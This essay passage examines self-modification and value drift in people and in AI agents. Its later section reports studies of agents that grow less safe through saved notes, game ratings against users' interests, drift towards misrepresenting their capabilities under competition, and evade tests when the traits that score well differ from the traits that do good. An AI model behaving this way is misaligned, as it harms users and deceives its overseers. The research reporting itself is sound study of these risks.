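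A permanent commitment is also risky because the alliance may not stay good. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year that it turns against the interests its members joined to protect. The chance of this happening is about 18 percent over twenty years and 63 percent over a century, and it approaches certainty for people who don't die. A fixed term might therefore keep most of the benefit with much less risk. Members could renew the commitment years before it expired, so that their allies would never face a final week when everyone's loyalty was about to lapse.

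### Threats and forced loyalty

Edits that make a promise believable can also make a threat believable. Suppose Ruth proposes how to split 100 with a client, and both get nothing if he refuses. A client who cares only about money will accept 1. But if he edits himself to be so enraged by any offer below 90 that he would rather get nothing, and Ruth learns this before she makes her offer, she will offer him 90. Winter and colleagues show that freely chosen motives can support any split of the money in this game.

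If Ruth had meanwhile made herself unable to offer more than 10, neither would get anything. In the game of chicken, each player can fight or retreat. In a version Winter and colleagues discuss, both players get 1 if both retreat, and both lose 10 if both fight. If only one fights, the fighter gets 2 and the other player loses 2. People in an experiment with these payoffs retreated 87 percent of the time. Someone who could delete her fear would be tempted to do so before her opponent did, since the first person to become visibly unable to retreat wins. If both did it at once, they would both lose 10. Omohundro's agent, which gives itself a desire for revenge to deter attackers, runs the same risk.

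Even promises that people keep can be bad for everyone else. In the story that gives the prisoner's dilemma its name, two suspects cooperate by refusing to confess. Criminals are often caught because their partners betray them, so a gang whose members could verify each other's loyalty would be much harder to break up. So would a group of translators who had all edited their minds to feel horror at charging less than the agreed price.

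People in power could also demand such edits. An employer might hire only applicants who proved their loyalty to the firm. The test would be voluntary, but the most loyal applicants would take it, and employers would then think worse of those who refused. That would give the next most loyal a reason to take it too, and eventually employers would treat any refusal as a sign of disloyalty, even from someone who only wanted privacy. Officers who might refuse to fire on a crowd limit what a ruler can safely order, and compulsory loyalty edits would remove that limit. So a technology that let Ruth's clients trust her could leave a whole country less protected, unless the law restricted who could demand an inspection and what they could ask about. The law might let a lender check that Ruth intended to repay a loan, for example, but forbid anyone to check which party she supported.

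### What evidence would settle the dispute

An experiment could test part of this now. Volunteers would play Ruth's dilemma with strangers for money. Each would first choose a fine, standing in for guilt, to pay if she exploited someone who cooperated. Some volunteers would see their partner's fine and others would not, and half of each group could secretly cancel their own fine before acting. If the theory is right, cooperation should be common only where partners can see the fines and nobody can cancel them. If volunteers also cooperated where they could cancel in secret, that would suggest people keep commitments for reasons the models leave out.

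But the experiment used a fine, so it could not show whether someone with an edited conscience would want to keep it. To test that, researchers would have to give people a reversible edit, wait, and then offer them a secret and profitable chance to cheat, with time to delete the edit first. They would need to repeat this with large stakes, since someone who kept the edit when offered a week's wages might delete it for a fortune. They would also have to measure how often inspectors missed deletions that people had arranged in advance through clinics or copies. If inspectors caught most deletions and few people made them, edited motives could support agreements that nobody can make today. If people could usually delete the edit in secret, trust would depend mainly on repeated dealings and enforceable law, as it largely does now.

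## What people choose when they can change their feelings or character

Nobody has ever been able to edit a mind precisely, so we don't know whether people would mostly guard their values, improve themselves or settle into pleasure. But there is some indirect evidence. Psychologists have asked people which mind-altering drugs they would take, and have tracked others who were trying to change their character. Philosophers have asked students whether they would choose an imaginary life of pleasure, and neurologists have treated a few patients whose mood rises and falls with a dial setting.

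### Pills for memory and pills for kindness

People seem more willing to change what they can do than who they are. In four studies, Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008, *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals*) asked young, healthy people about drugs that would enhance their social, emotional or cognitive traits. The volunteers were much more reluctant to enhance traits they thought fundamental to their identity, such as being comfortable in company, than traits like concentration.

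Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008) reports how people ranked 19 such traits from least to most fundamental. Reflexes, rote memory and wakefulness ranked lowest, and self-confidence, empathy and kindness ranked highest. Ruth's fluent Finnish would come fourth. Faster emotional recovery, which she might want after her brother's death, would come twelfth, and a better mood sixteenth. The worry people mentioned most often was that they would no longer be authentic.

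This resembles goal preservation, but people seem to have been protecting their present character more than the goals it serves. Someone who values kindness, and who judges the future by her present values, has no obvious reason to refuse a pill that makes her kinder. Yet people considered kindness the most fundamental trait, and they were least willing to enhance fundamental traits.

Riis and colleagues found that people who thought an enhancement morally acceptable were much more likely to want it legal, but no more willing to take it themselves. A country might therefore legalise an edit that few of its citizens want, or ban one that many would use.

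The economist Robin Hanson summarised the result on his blog, Overcoming Bias, as showing that few people want to improve their empathy or self-control. The blog Philosophy, et cetera (2009) objected that the volunteers had only been reluctant to take a drug to improve these traits. Hanson's readers suggested other explanations. People may not like to admit that they lack kindness, or may have imagined being kinder to everyone, including those who would exploit it. Ruth could reasonably refuse a pill that would make her gentler with a client who cheats her and still wish she were more patient with her sister.

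The reluctance was also easy to remove. When Riis and colleagues advertised a drug as enabling a person's true self instead of enhancing it, people became more interested and no longer preferred enhancements to less fundamental traits. If one line of advertising can do this, people's sense of identity would not be much of an obstacle to a company selling mood edits. But the volunteers were only saying what they would do, and some might have hesitated to take a real pill. There doesn't seem to be a published replication, which matters because the result depends so much on wording.

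Some of the resistance to changing character is probably to the use of pills rather than to the change itself. In an American experiment, 293 people read about a 13-year-old bully who was offered a programme to increase empathy. *What drives public attitudes towards moral bioenhancement and why it matters* explains that some read that the programme used a pill and others that it used a video game. The researchers then asked whether all children should have to take part. *Public Attitudes Towards Moral Enhancement. Evidence that Means Matter Morally* reports that support was 1.33 standard deviations higher among those who read about the game. If the answers were roughly normally distributed, the average person in that group was more supportive than about nine in ten of those who read about the pill. People may therefore accept a change of character through coaching that they would refuse from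 a device, and their objections to the device could fade once it was familiar.

### Which traits people try to change

Most people would like to be somewhat different. Reynolds (2020) cites a 2016 finding that 78 percent wanted more of at least one of the "Big Five", the broad traits psychologists use to describe personality: extraversion, emotional stability, conscientiousness, agreeableness and openness to experience. When Erica Baranski and colleagues (2021) asked more than 13,000 students in over 50 countries, about 60 percent said they were trying to change their personality. The share ranged from about a fifth in Kenya to about four-fifths in Thailand, so culture seems to matter a great deal. Emotional stability was the most common aim.

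People who sign up for help choose much the same things. *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention* uses data from a three-month trial in which people picked one trait to change and practised with a smartphone coach. Of the 552 who filled in questionnaires before and after, 168 wanted fewer negative emotions, 140 wanted to be more conscientious, 110 more extraverted and 44 more open to experience. No other goal was chosen by more than 44 people, so at most 8 percent chose to increase their agreeableness, the trait closest to kindness.

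Jessie Sun and Geoffrey Goodwin (2020) asked 800 participants how much they wanted to change various traits in themselves, and asked 958 of their close acquaintances how much they wanted the participants to change. Both groups were less interested in changes to moral traits, such as honesty and compassion, than in changes to anxiety or productivity. This was still true after Sun and Goodwin allowed for how much of each trait the participants had, so already having plenty of kindness does not fully explain the difference.

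However, whether people choose to work on a moral trait may depend on how many options they have and whether they have just thought about it. In a five-week programme, 179 people learned how they scored on certain traits, reflected briefly, and then chose to work on either compassion or conscientiousness. Almost half of them, 87, chose compassion, the moral trait.

People also improve themselves by their own standards, which may not be anyone else's. The psychologist Nathan Hudson asked people about the "dark triad" of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others). According to Southern Methodist University's *A surprising way to tamp down ugly Dark Triad personality traits*, most people with high scores did not want to change their narcissism or psychopathy, and most wanted to become more Machiavellian. Goal preservation would predict this. It is also worrying,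 because the people most tempted to delete their conscience may be those whose consciences are already weakest.

### How far they get

At present, people who want to change their character also have to act on that wish. *You Have to Follow Through* (Hudson, Briley and colleagues, 2018) tracked 377 students for 15 weeks and let them choose small weekly tasks suited to the traits they wanted. Students who completed more tasks changed more. Accepting tasks without completing them did not help.

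The effort of changing one's personality acts somewhat like a waiting period that a society might require before people edit their minds. A student who wants to be outgoing only on the morning after a bad party will, within a few days, stop doing the tasks meant to change her. If she could make the change in a minute, she might do so that same morning. Studies of people who worked for months at changing may therefore provide evidence of their settled wishes but little evidence of their passing ones.

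Even people who persist change only moderately. In the smartphone trial, Mirjam Stieger and colleagues (2021) found that people who wanted more of a trait rated themselves about half a standard deviation higher on it after three months, enough to move an average person to about the 70th percentile. Their friends and relatives also noticed a change, but put it at about a third of a standard deviation. People who wanted less of a trait thought they had succeeded, but their friends saw no clear difference.

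The changes were still there three months after the coaching ended. That partly answers whether such changes last or fade, a question raised in the plan for the trial, *PEACH, a smartphone- and conversational agent-based coaching intervention for intentional personality change*. But three months is short compared with a life. Of the 1,523 people who filled in the first questionnaire, nearly two-thirds are missing from the group of 552, and those who dropped out may well have changed less. The control group also waited only a month before getting the coach, so nobody knows exactly how much of the later change the coaching caused.

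Psychotherapy doesn't seem to change personality any faster. *Personality Traits and Psychopathology Over the Course of Six Months* (Hengartner, von Wyl and colleagues, 2020) followed 47 outpatients in Zurich and found modest changes in neuroticism, extraversion and openness. Agreeableness and conscientiousness hardly changed on average, and patients mostly kept their rank within the group on all five traits. The study was small and had no untreated group, but it fits the broader evidence that adults change slowly even with professional help.

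Some changes don't require the person to want them. The same university's *Which personality traits can be improved without personal motivation* describes a later study by Hudson. It suggests that a company could train an employee to be more conscientious even if he had no interest in changing, though it probably couldn't make him more emotionally stable. If that is right, an employer who wanted workers not to care about having weekends off would already have a weak tool for changing them.

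People may also change more than they intended. Researchers at Michigan State University and the University of Granada found that people who became more empathetic also gave more weight to liberal political values. The psychologist William Chopik says in *The unintended consequence of becoming an empathetic person* (Brooks, 2020) that they may not have meant to change their political values. This suggests that editing a feeling might also alter a vote, although something else in those people's lives might have changed both their empathy and their politics.

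### Offers of a perfect life

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick imagined an "experience machine". You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, believing that you were writing a great novel or making a friend. He expected most people to refuse, and philosophers have often used the thought experiment to argue against hedonism, the view that only pleasure makes a life good for the person living it. Entering the machine would be close to wireheading, except that you would also have the illusion of living a life.

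Most people refuse Nozick's offer. Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, presented it to 79 first-year marketing and philosophy students, and 66 preferred reality. But the answers change greatly with the details of the offer.

Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked 72 American students to imagine that they were already in a machine and could leave. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that 54 percent wanted to return to reality when they knew nothing about their real lives, 13 percent when a maximum-security prison awaited them, and half when they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. De Brigard concluded that people were attached to the life they knew, whether or not it was real. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he adds that risk aversion may also influence the choice.

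De Brigard's groups were small, with only 24 students in the prison version. Leaving the machine also meant leaving everyone they had ever known. The philosopher Basil Smith put more emphasis on having to start life again. In his more varied sample, 71 percent chose to stay, compared with 59 percent in the most similar version of De Brigard's question. Some of what looks like inertia may therefore be loyalty to friends, even if those friends are simulated.

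| Experiment | The choice | Share choosing the machine or pill |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Enter the machine yourself | 16% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Enter the machine yourself, in a shorter description | 29% |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine, knowing nothing about real life | 46% |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine, when real life is luxury in Monaco | 50% |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine, when real life is prison | 87% |
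| Weijers | Advise a stranger who has spent half his life in the machine and been happier there | 55% |
| Rowland | Advise the same stranger, when he would be equally happy either way | 10% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Take a pill that gives pleasant feelings | 53% |

Weijers tried to keep familiarity from favoring reality by asking about a stranger called Boris, who had alternated between reality and a machine all his life. In an earlier version, 60 percent of 124 students thought Boris should choose the machine. When he had no such history, 48 percent of 93 students thought so, which suggests that familiarity accounted for about twelve percentage points. But 48 percent is still three times the share who would enter the machine themselves, though this comparison is rough because the experiments took place in different years with different wording. *The experience machine and the expertise defense*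 (Löhr 2019) also describes people who refuse the machine for themselves but would advise a stranger to enter it. Officials choosing for a whole population might therefore choose bliss for people who would refuse it if asked.

Boris also had much more fun in the machine than outside it. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, asked 81 people online about two equally happy lives, one in the machine and one in reality. Seventy-three chose reality, and seven of the other eight had either ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* objects that Rowland gave people no way to answer that the lives were equally good. He had anticipated this by asking for reasons, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. His result seems fairly solid, and it means that most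 people value reality but some will give it up for enough pleasure. In a society with safe wireheading, the pleasure on offer could be very great.

The last row of the table is probably the most relevant to people who edit their own minds. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) replaced the machine with a pill, and the share of people who would accept rose from 29 to 53 percent. The pill is much more like Ruth's mood edit than a tank is, because someone who takes it still sees the real world and meets real people. Philosophers may regard it as a different question for the same reason.

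The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that about a third of the students who turned down Weijers's offer of the machine seemed to ignore what he had told them, for example by worrying that it would break. Others mentioned their responsibilities, and one philosopher in Löhr's study said he could not ignore his husband and son. Such answers are some of the best evidence available for predicting what people would do, though philosophers treat them as distortions because they want to know only what is good for the person choosing. Ruth might stay out of the machine for the sake of her brother's children. If the children entered machines of their own, she would lose that reason, so the first people to enter could make it easier for the rest to follow.

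### A dial connected to the brain

Animals and patients have had real but crude control over their own reward. James Olds and Peter Milner (1954) put electrodes into the brains of rats and let them press a lever for a short burst of current. With the electrode in the right place, some rats pressed it hundreds of times an hour. This shows how strongly direct stimulation can drive behaviour, but a rat in a bare box has little else to do and can't ask anyone to restrict its access to the lever. Constant pressing also doesn't prove that the rat feels constant pleasure, since an animal can keep seeking something it doesn't much enjoy.

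A person with a similar device did ask for help. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* retells a case from 1986 in which surgeons implanted an electrode in a middle-aged American woman's thalamus to relieve chronic pain, and gave her a control to use when the pain was bad. She found the stimulation erotic. Over two years she lost interest in her husband and children, sometimes spent whole days using the device, and developed an open sore on the finger she used to adjust the current. She kept using it even though the stimulation also gave her episodes of irregular heartbeat.

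According to the report by Russell Portenoy and colleagues, the patient sometimes begged her family to limit her access to the stimulator's control, then soon demanded it back. Her judgement changed, as Gandhi's does in the pill example, but hers changed back and forth. She had a kind of Ulysses pact, which failed because her family gave in. Her case shows that a human can collapse into self-stimulation, but we can't infer from it how common this would be, since doctors write up such cases because they are unusual.

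Matthis Synofzik, a neurologist in Tübingen, met a patient with milder wishes. The 33-year-old man had an electrode in his nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, to treat severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. While adjusting the device, Synofzik tried different voltages and asked him to rate his happiness and anxiety from 1 to 10. At one volt, his happiness was about 2 and his anxiety 8. At two volts, they were 3 and 6. At four volts, his happiness reached 10 and he felt no anxiety. At five, he called the feeling "fantastic but a bit too much", and his anxiety rose to 7.

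Synofzik and the patient agreed on three volts, which made the patient feel about normal. The next day he asked for a higher setting because he wanted to be "a little happier" over the following weeks. Synofzik refused, and the man went home but eventually stopped coming to his check-ups. Although he had felt ecstatic the day before, he asked only to be a little happier, so he doesn't seem to have wanted to give up everything for pleasure. But nobody knows what he would have asked for a month later if Synofzik had agreed.

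Specialists disagree about whether such requests would grow. Helen Mayberg, who pioneered brain stimulation for depression, told Lone Frank, a science writer whose book Nautilus excerpted, that people with electrodes in the reward system would end up demanding more and more current. Mayberg stimulates a different area, and sees her work as removing pain so that patients can then build their own lives, which they have to do themselves. Thomas Schläpfer, a psychiatrist who targets the reward system, said his team had never seen even mild mania in its patients, and that the worst reaction to too much current was a tingling, as if from too much coffee. Both have an interest in their own method, and neither has let patients choose their own current over a period of years.

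Some patients value the feeling a treatment gives them even when it doesn't do what it was meant to. Schermer's *Health, Happiness and Human Enhancement* discusses a woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder who was very happy with her brain stimulation although it had not reduced her symptoms. Albert Leentjens and colleagues (2004) describe a man with Parkinson's disease who became manic when his stimulator was on and was bedridden when it was off. His doctors could not find a setting that helped him move without causing mania. They switched the stimulator off so that he could think clearly, judged him competent to decide, and asked which he preferred. He chose to keep it on and live in a psychiatric hospital. He may have wanted only to be able to move, rather than to be manic, but he was thinking clearly when he decided to accept the change to his mind.

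### A year with the dial

None of these people could edit themselves easily and precisely and then change back. Still, the evidence fits cautious self-improvement better than mass collapse or a general freeze, at least for people's first edits. People mostly want to be calmer, better organised and more outgoing, and they are wary of anything that seems to replace who they are. The evidence is much weaker for later edits. A slogan, or a pill instead of a tank, was enough to change many answers, and one patient with direct control of reward kept using it despite sincerely wanting to stop. Hardly anyone has studied whether people would edit their values, as opposed to their moods and habits.

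A better study could recruit 200 patients who already have a stimulator that affects their mood and let them adjust it themselves for a year, within limits their doctors thought safe. Before starting, each patient would write down the highest setting they would approve of and how often they would want to use it. In some months, chosen at random, the device would return to its medical setting every morning, and patients who wanted a higher setting would have to turn it up again. In the other months, it would stay wherever they had left it. Comparing the two kinds of month would show how much the settings patients use depend on what the device does when they leave it alone.

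Patients could also choose a maximum setting and lock the dial below it for a month at a time. If people mainly guard their values, many would use the lock and few would go beyond what they had written down. If they mainly want to function better, they might turn the dial up for a difficult week and down again afterwards. If they drift towards seeking pleasure, their settings would creep upwards, they would leave the lock unused, and relatives would report that the patient had lost interest in them. Researchers would have to ask patients what they thought of their choices both at the higher setting and back at the medical one, since patients might give opposite answers.

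If none of the 200 patients with implants lost control, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5 percent, which would be 120 million people in a population of eight billion. The patients are also ill and may want relief more than others do, so their rate may not hold for the general population.

Character would need a separate trial. Researchers could offer people who had finished three months of coaching the same pay to continue in the same direction, stop where they were, or practise reversing the change. They could repeat the offer every three months for several years, each time showing participants what they had first written about who they wanted to become. If most people stopped near that description, drift would look less likely. If they kept moving past it and approved of the change each time, they would be behaving much like Gandhi, even though no one had paid them to prefer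 one direction.

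## What has been observed in AI agents that alter themselves

Some AI agents, which are language models equipped to carry out tasks over many steps, can already change parts of themselves while researchers watch and keep a copy of every earlier version. Bostrom, Omohundro and others who write about self-modification often mean such agents as well as people. Most experiments on these agents since 2025 are relevant to drift, and at least one is directly relevant to selection.

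### What an agent can change

An agent's memory is a store of notes from earlier tasks, which the model reads before starting a new one. Ruth would be in a similar position if she forgot each day's work overnight and read her diary every morning. A misleading entry could change how she treated her clients without changing what she cared about. An agent's written instructions, usually called the system prompt, set its role and goals. They can include a list of values, but the model already has habits from its training and may follow the list only loosely.

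Tools and code are more like abilities, so an agent that writes itself a program for unpacking files has done something like learning Finnish. The deepest change is to the weights, the billions of numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model responds to any text. New weights can alter whatever the model has in place of values, but nobody can reliably find the numbers that hold one value and change only those. In practice, an agent trains on some task, and researchers then check what else has changed. So none of these agents can edit themselves the way Ruth would if she stopped caring about her brother and otherwise stayed the same.

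### Side effects of getting better at a job

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied agents that changed their memory, tools, weights or workflow (the way an agent's parts pass work to each other). In one experiment that left its weights unchanged, a coding agent went through three rounds of ordinary software repairs and wrote itself a summary of useful strategies. Its refusal rate for requests for harmful code was 99.4 percent before this and 54.4 percent when it was given the summary. The share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent.

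In another experiment, the researchers wrote 40 short histories of an agent's actions and ratings and gave them to seven leading models. In more than 60 percent of cases, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated what had earned good ratings, against the interests of the customer or the firm. None of them did this without the histories. One medical agent, whose reassuring manner had earned good ratings, advised a patient who had been shot to take deep breaths.

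Memory could also change an agent suddenly. A simulated customer-service agent behaved steadily for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. By round 60 it was giving many more unsafe answers. Changes to weights were more gradual. Models that trained themselves on coding problems of their own invention became less safe over 200 steps, even when the problems contained nothing openly harmful. Extra safety training raised one model's share of safe answers only from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, still below its original level.

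Changing an agent system's workflow had a similar effect. Its refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36 to 6 percent after an automatic search for a better way to organise coding work. The new workflow seemed harmless because it only produced three solutions and picked the best, but the answer it picked for a harmful request was often the most complete one.

These agents became less careful as a side effect of saving lessons or retraining, which their designers had set them up to do. None of them chose to become less careful, and the change did not come from careful agents dying out while careless ones multiplied. Comparisons with the same agent before the change, or without its memory, are good evidence that the added material caused the change. But the coding experiment does not show whether the content of the notes mattered or whether any long text about programming would have had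 the same effect.

It is also unclear how much of this is value drift. If deleting the notes brings back the refusals, the agent was probably following misleading notes, and its dispositions had changed little. When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its notes as references and make its own decisions, refusals rose to 66.9 percent, so some of the problem was that the agent relied too much on its notes. The retrained models are a better example of drift, because their behavior doesn't depend on stored notes.

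### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

An agent that decides what to change about itself is closer to Ruth with her device. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six models an empty system prompt and the tools to write a new one, test it in conversation, and either adopt it or declare that they had finished. Each model had three runs in which it was free to do anything, including nothing, three in which it had to make itself happier, and three in which it had to make itself better by any standard it chose.

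Two Claude models stopped in all 18 of their runs, usually within a few revisions. GPT-4o, an older model, stopped in one of its nine runs, and when Stroganov let one of the others continue, it reached version 101 without stopping. Part of the difference was that Claude Opus 4.5 rejected about 72 percent of its own drafts, while GPT-4o rejected about 4 percent.

Stroganov then had answers written under the old and new instructions and asked the model, running under the old instructions, to pick the better one without knowing which was which. GPT-4o never showed a consistent preference in 20 comparisons, although it had justified its changes as improvements. For GPT-5.1, answers written under the new instructions won 3 comparisons and lost 8. GPT-5.1 thus kept making changes that its previous version more often judged worse than better, whereas the man in the Gandhi example approves of the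 next small step at each stage.

The values the models wrote down were much more stable than the wording. Honesty, clarity and curiosity still appeared after a hundred revisions. In the free runs, a search of 134 prompts for words about domination, deception or seeking power found none. This is mildly reassuring, but the models' weights never changed, so we would expect the values they wrote down to stay similar.

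Of the instructions in these experiments, the one to become happier came closest to an offer of wireheading. No model pursued happiness when it was free to choose. When told to, the models focused on themselves, and in 8 of 18 runs the final prompt no longer mentioned a user to help. One GPT-4o run ended with a passage about finding joy in the dance of existence. But writing that one is joyful is not known to produce any joy in a language model, so these runs are weak evidence of what a being that could feel pleasure would do if it could adjust that pleasure directly.

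Written values can still affect what an agent does. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) gave coding agents one of four short value statements and let them improve a program over 15 sessions. They ran each statement ten times on each of six tasks. One control group read that it had no values, and another read irrelevant text of similar length. Agents told to value openness and bold changes beat the group told it had no values in about 69% of comparisons, while agents told to value caution and tradition beat that group in about 37%. The irrelevant text made no clear difference.

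In those runs the agents could not change their values. When Liang and colleagues let them revise the statements, the performance gap narrowed, because the best group got worse and the worst got better. Perhaps the agents rewrote whatever they were given towards the model's default tendencies. If so, agents would drift even without competition, and different agents would become more alike.

### Moltbook and other populations

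Moltbook, a social network with Reddit-like posts and votes, opened to AI agents only in late January 2026. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) reports that governance, religion and mutual aid appeared there within days, but concludes that much of this was an "illusion of sociality".

*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is more pessimistic. It describes agents joining an invented lobster religion, "Crustafarianism", and others adding details to a plan for destroying civilisation. These cases were hand-picked, so they don't show how common such behaviour was. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) measured drift in what agents posted and found that it was generally modest and had no common direction. The agents that posted most changed least, whereas we would expect them to change most if taking part eroded their characters. The two findings are compatible,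 because agents can post steadily on the same topics and still become less safe.

Wang and colleagues also ran two small closed systems of agents, built on the model Qwen3-8B, for 20 rounds. In one, the agents retrained on questions they set each other, and in the other they saved summaries of their conversations. In both systems, the agents became less truthful and easier to trick into giving harmful answers. In the retraining system, the average harm score rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 5. The starting score was already high, and there was no comparison group with outside correction.

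They go further and argue that no society of agents can keep improving itself, stay isolated and remain safe all at once. Each round of training uses a finite sample of the agents' own output, so rare kinds of good behaviour may be missing from it. If a certain kind of refusal makes up one output in 10,000 and the agents train on 10,000 outputs, there is about a 37 percent chance that the sample contains no example, and then nothing in that round directly maintains the habit. This is a plausible way for agents to forget things, but the argument is much weaker as a proof of impossibility. The central inequality rules out isolated agents gaining information about human standards, but it doesn't rule out their keeping what they have. Showing that they lose it requires further assumptions about how training works.

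Competition can push self-rewriting agents towards deception. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents bid against each other for contracts and revised their own instructions after reflecting on the results. Across 50 scenarios and six agents, they drifted towards misrepresenting what they could do and rationalised doing so. Nobody removed the losing agents, so the drift came from agents revising themselves rather than from deceptive agents replacing honest ones.

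### A market that paid for the wrong thing

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of selection alone. Populations of 20 agents worked on hard multiplication problems for 25 rounds. The agents all used the same model and differed only in their system prompts. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one took its place, with a reworded copy of a successful agent's prompt. The agents never learned the rules of the market, had no memory and got no feedback, so they could not have planned anything.

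In one market, every answer earned 100 units, right or wrong, and each token of output (a short piece of text) cost 1 unit. At the starting average of 309 tokens, an agent with 1,000 units lost 209 a round and went bankrupt in the fifth. Agents whose prompts required silence and forbade written working lasted longer and left more copies. By the end, the average answer used 160 tokens and accuracy had fallen from 37 to 10 percent. In eight of the ten runs, every surviving agent descended from a single founder.

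A second market fined agents for mistakes but did not charge for tokens, and accuracy rose to 94 percent. In a control that removed agents at random, accuracy rose from 38 to 67 percent, a change that could have been chance, so the rewording itself does not explain the collapse.

This is the clearest evidence so far for one step in the argument that competition destroys what people value. Accuracy fell in the first market because it used up tokens and earned nothing, much as Ruth's weekends use up hours and bring in no clients. Nobody set out to get rid of it. But few real customers would go on paying for answers that were wrong nine times in ten, so the result matters most where buyers can't check what they get, or where what is lost is something they never wanted to buy, such as the worker's enjoyment of her job.

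| Study | Did the agents choose the change? | Did selection act on them? | Was there a control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | No | Not on agents, though one search kept the best workflow | The same agents before the change or without memory |
| Stroganov | Yes, within the instruction | No | No separate group, but a blind comparison with earlier prompts |
| Liang and colleagues | Only when free to revise their values | No | Yes, no values and irrelevant text |
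| Wang and colleagues | No | No | No |
| *Evolving Deception* | They wrote it, under competition | No, losers stayed | Versions guided towards honesty or deception |
| Pilgrim and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes, random removal |

### Two arguments that go beyond the experiments

The first argument is that selection among real AI models could spread traits that nobody intended. Developers reuse the data and methods behind models that do well in tests and drop those behind models that do badly. A trait that helped a model look good would then spread whether or not it was good. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) models this with imaginary "beliefs", each with one score for how good it looks in a test and another for how much good it does. If the two scores follow a bell curve with correlation ρ, the share of beliefs that look good but do harm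 is 1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/(2π). Even at a correlation of 0.8, that is about one in ten before any selection.

In one set of Eicher's runs, 10 percent of the beliefs came from a deceptive group, and by the end 32 percent of the beliefs in the population looked good but did harm. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the second also counts harmful beliefs from the other groups. Better tests and better testers together reduced the problem. The runs didn't involve a language model, so the study remains an argument whose conclusions depend on the numbers Eicher put in.

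Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry warned in 2026 that evolvable AI could bring a major transition in evolution. Maarten Boudry replied that such AI is domesticated, so it is not yet a Darwinian threat. Human control makes it easier to stop a bad trend, but breeders can still produce traits they didn't want, such as the breathing problems of flat-faced dogs.

The second argument concerns long-term memory. Suppose a company tests an agent, finds it reliable, and leaves it running for a year. The agent writes notes about what worked, later notes build on earlier ones, and other copies of the agent read them. The notes might eventually give the agent aims that its developers would have rejected, and retesting the same model without the notes would not reveal the problem.

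Experiments have covered only parts of this scenario. In a small test, *Layered Mutability* (2026) replaced a model's cautious self-description with a decisive one, let it build up memories, and then restored the cautious description. The model kept some of its decisive manner. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that recent models usually kept to their goal in a simulated stock-trading task, but many could still drift when they took over the record of an agent that had already drifted. Likewise, a friend who restored Ruth's old values might also have to deal with what she had learned while she was without them.

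### How far the comparison with people goes

Ruth's love for her brother rests on decades of shared life, and she would object to losing it. Outsiders trained these agents, whose habit of refusing harmful requests may be a fairly thin layer on top of everything else they learned. That habit can weaken after three rounds of software repairs, but this is little evidence of how easily a settled human attachment would weaken.

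The agents also had little chance to defend what they valued. Shao and colleagues did not ask the original coding agent whether it would accept notes that made it less careful, and most of the other agents had no way to decline an update. So the experiments barely test the theoretical prediction that an agent will protect its goals if it foresees the effects of a change. To test that, researchers would have to show an agent the likely effects in advance and let it refuse. They would also have to check its later behaviour, because an agent's description of itself may not match what it does, as *MicroVerse* (2026) warns about agents that revise their own stated values.

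It took little to change the agents in Shao and colleagues' experiments. They learned from whatever had earned good ratings, without anyone editing their values or any rival pressuring them. This finding carries over best to people, who also learn this way. A clerk who gets praised for generous refunds may come to give too many, and she might go wrong faster if she could install each lesson permanently.

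Researchers could correct their agents by deleting the notes or restoring the saved weights. The researchers were outside the experiment and had not learned the same lessons as the agents. A society where everyone updated themselves from the same ratings might have no such outsiders.

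## Consent, contracts, punishment and votes when persons can change

Researchers can restore an AI agent's earlier weights without asking it. But Ruth's sister would need legal authority to restore Ruth's earlier values, and judges usually base that authority on what the person herself wants. If Ruth has changed a lot, a judge may have to choose between what she asked for before the change and what she asks for now. Courts and governments would face similar choices about her debts, crimes and vote.

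### The young Russian and his wife

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes a nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit large estates in a few years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife consents to revoke it. He also makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks her to revoke it, because the man asking would be only his "corrupted later self", but in middle age he does ask.

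Most people think that anyone of sound mind can release another person from a promise made to him, and the middle-aged Russian is of sound mind. Parfit thinks the Russian's wife could still reasonably feel bound, because she made her promise to a young man who in some sense no longer exists. In Parfit's view, there is no deep fact about being the same person beyond links such as memories, intentions and character. These links vary in strength and usually weaken over decades.

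Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, points out that this reasoning also counts against the young man. If a promise can bind only the self who makes it, he has no right to give away land that a later self will inherit. If twenty years have made him a new self, they have probably made his wife one too, so she is no longer bound either. Beck adds that if losing his ideals amounts to dying, she is now his widow and can no longer consent to anything as his wife.

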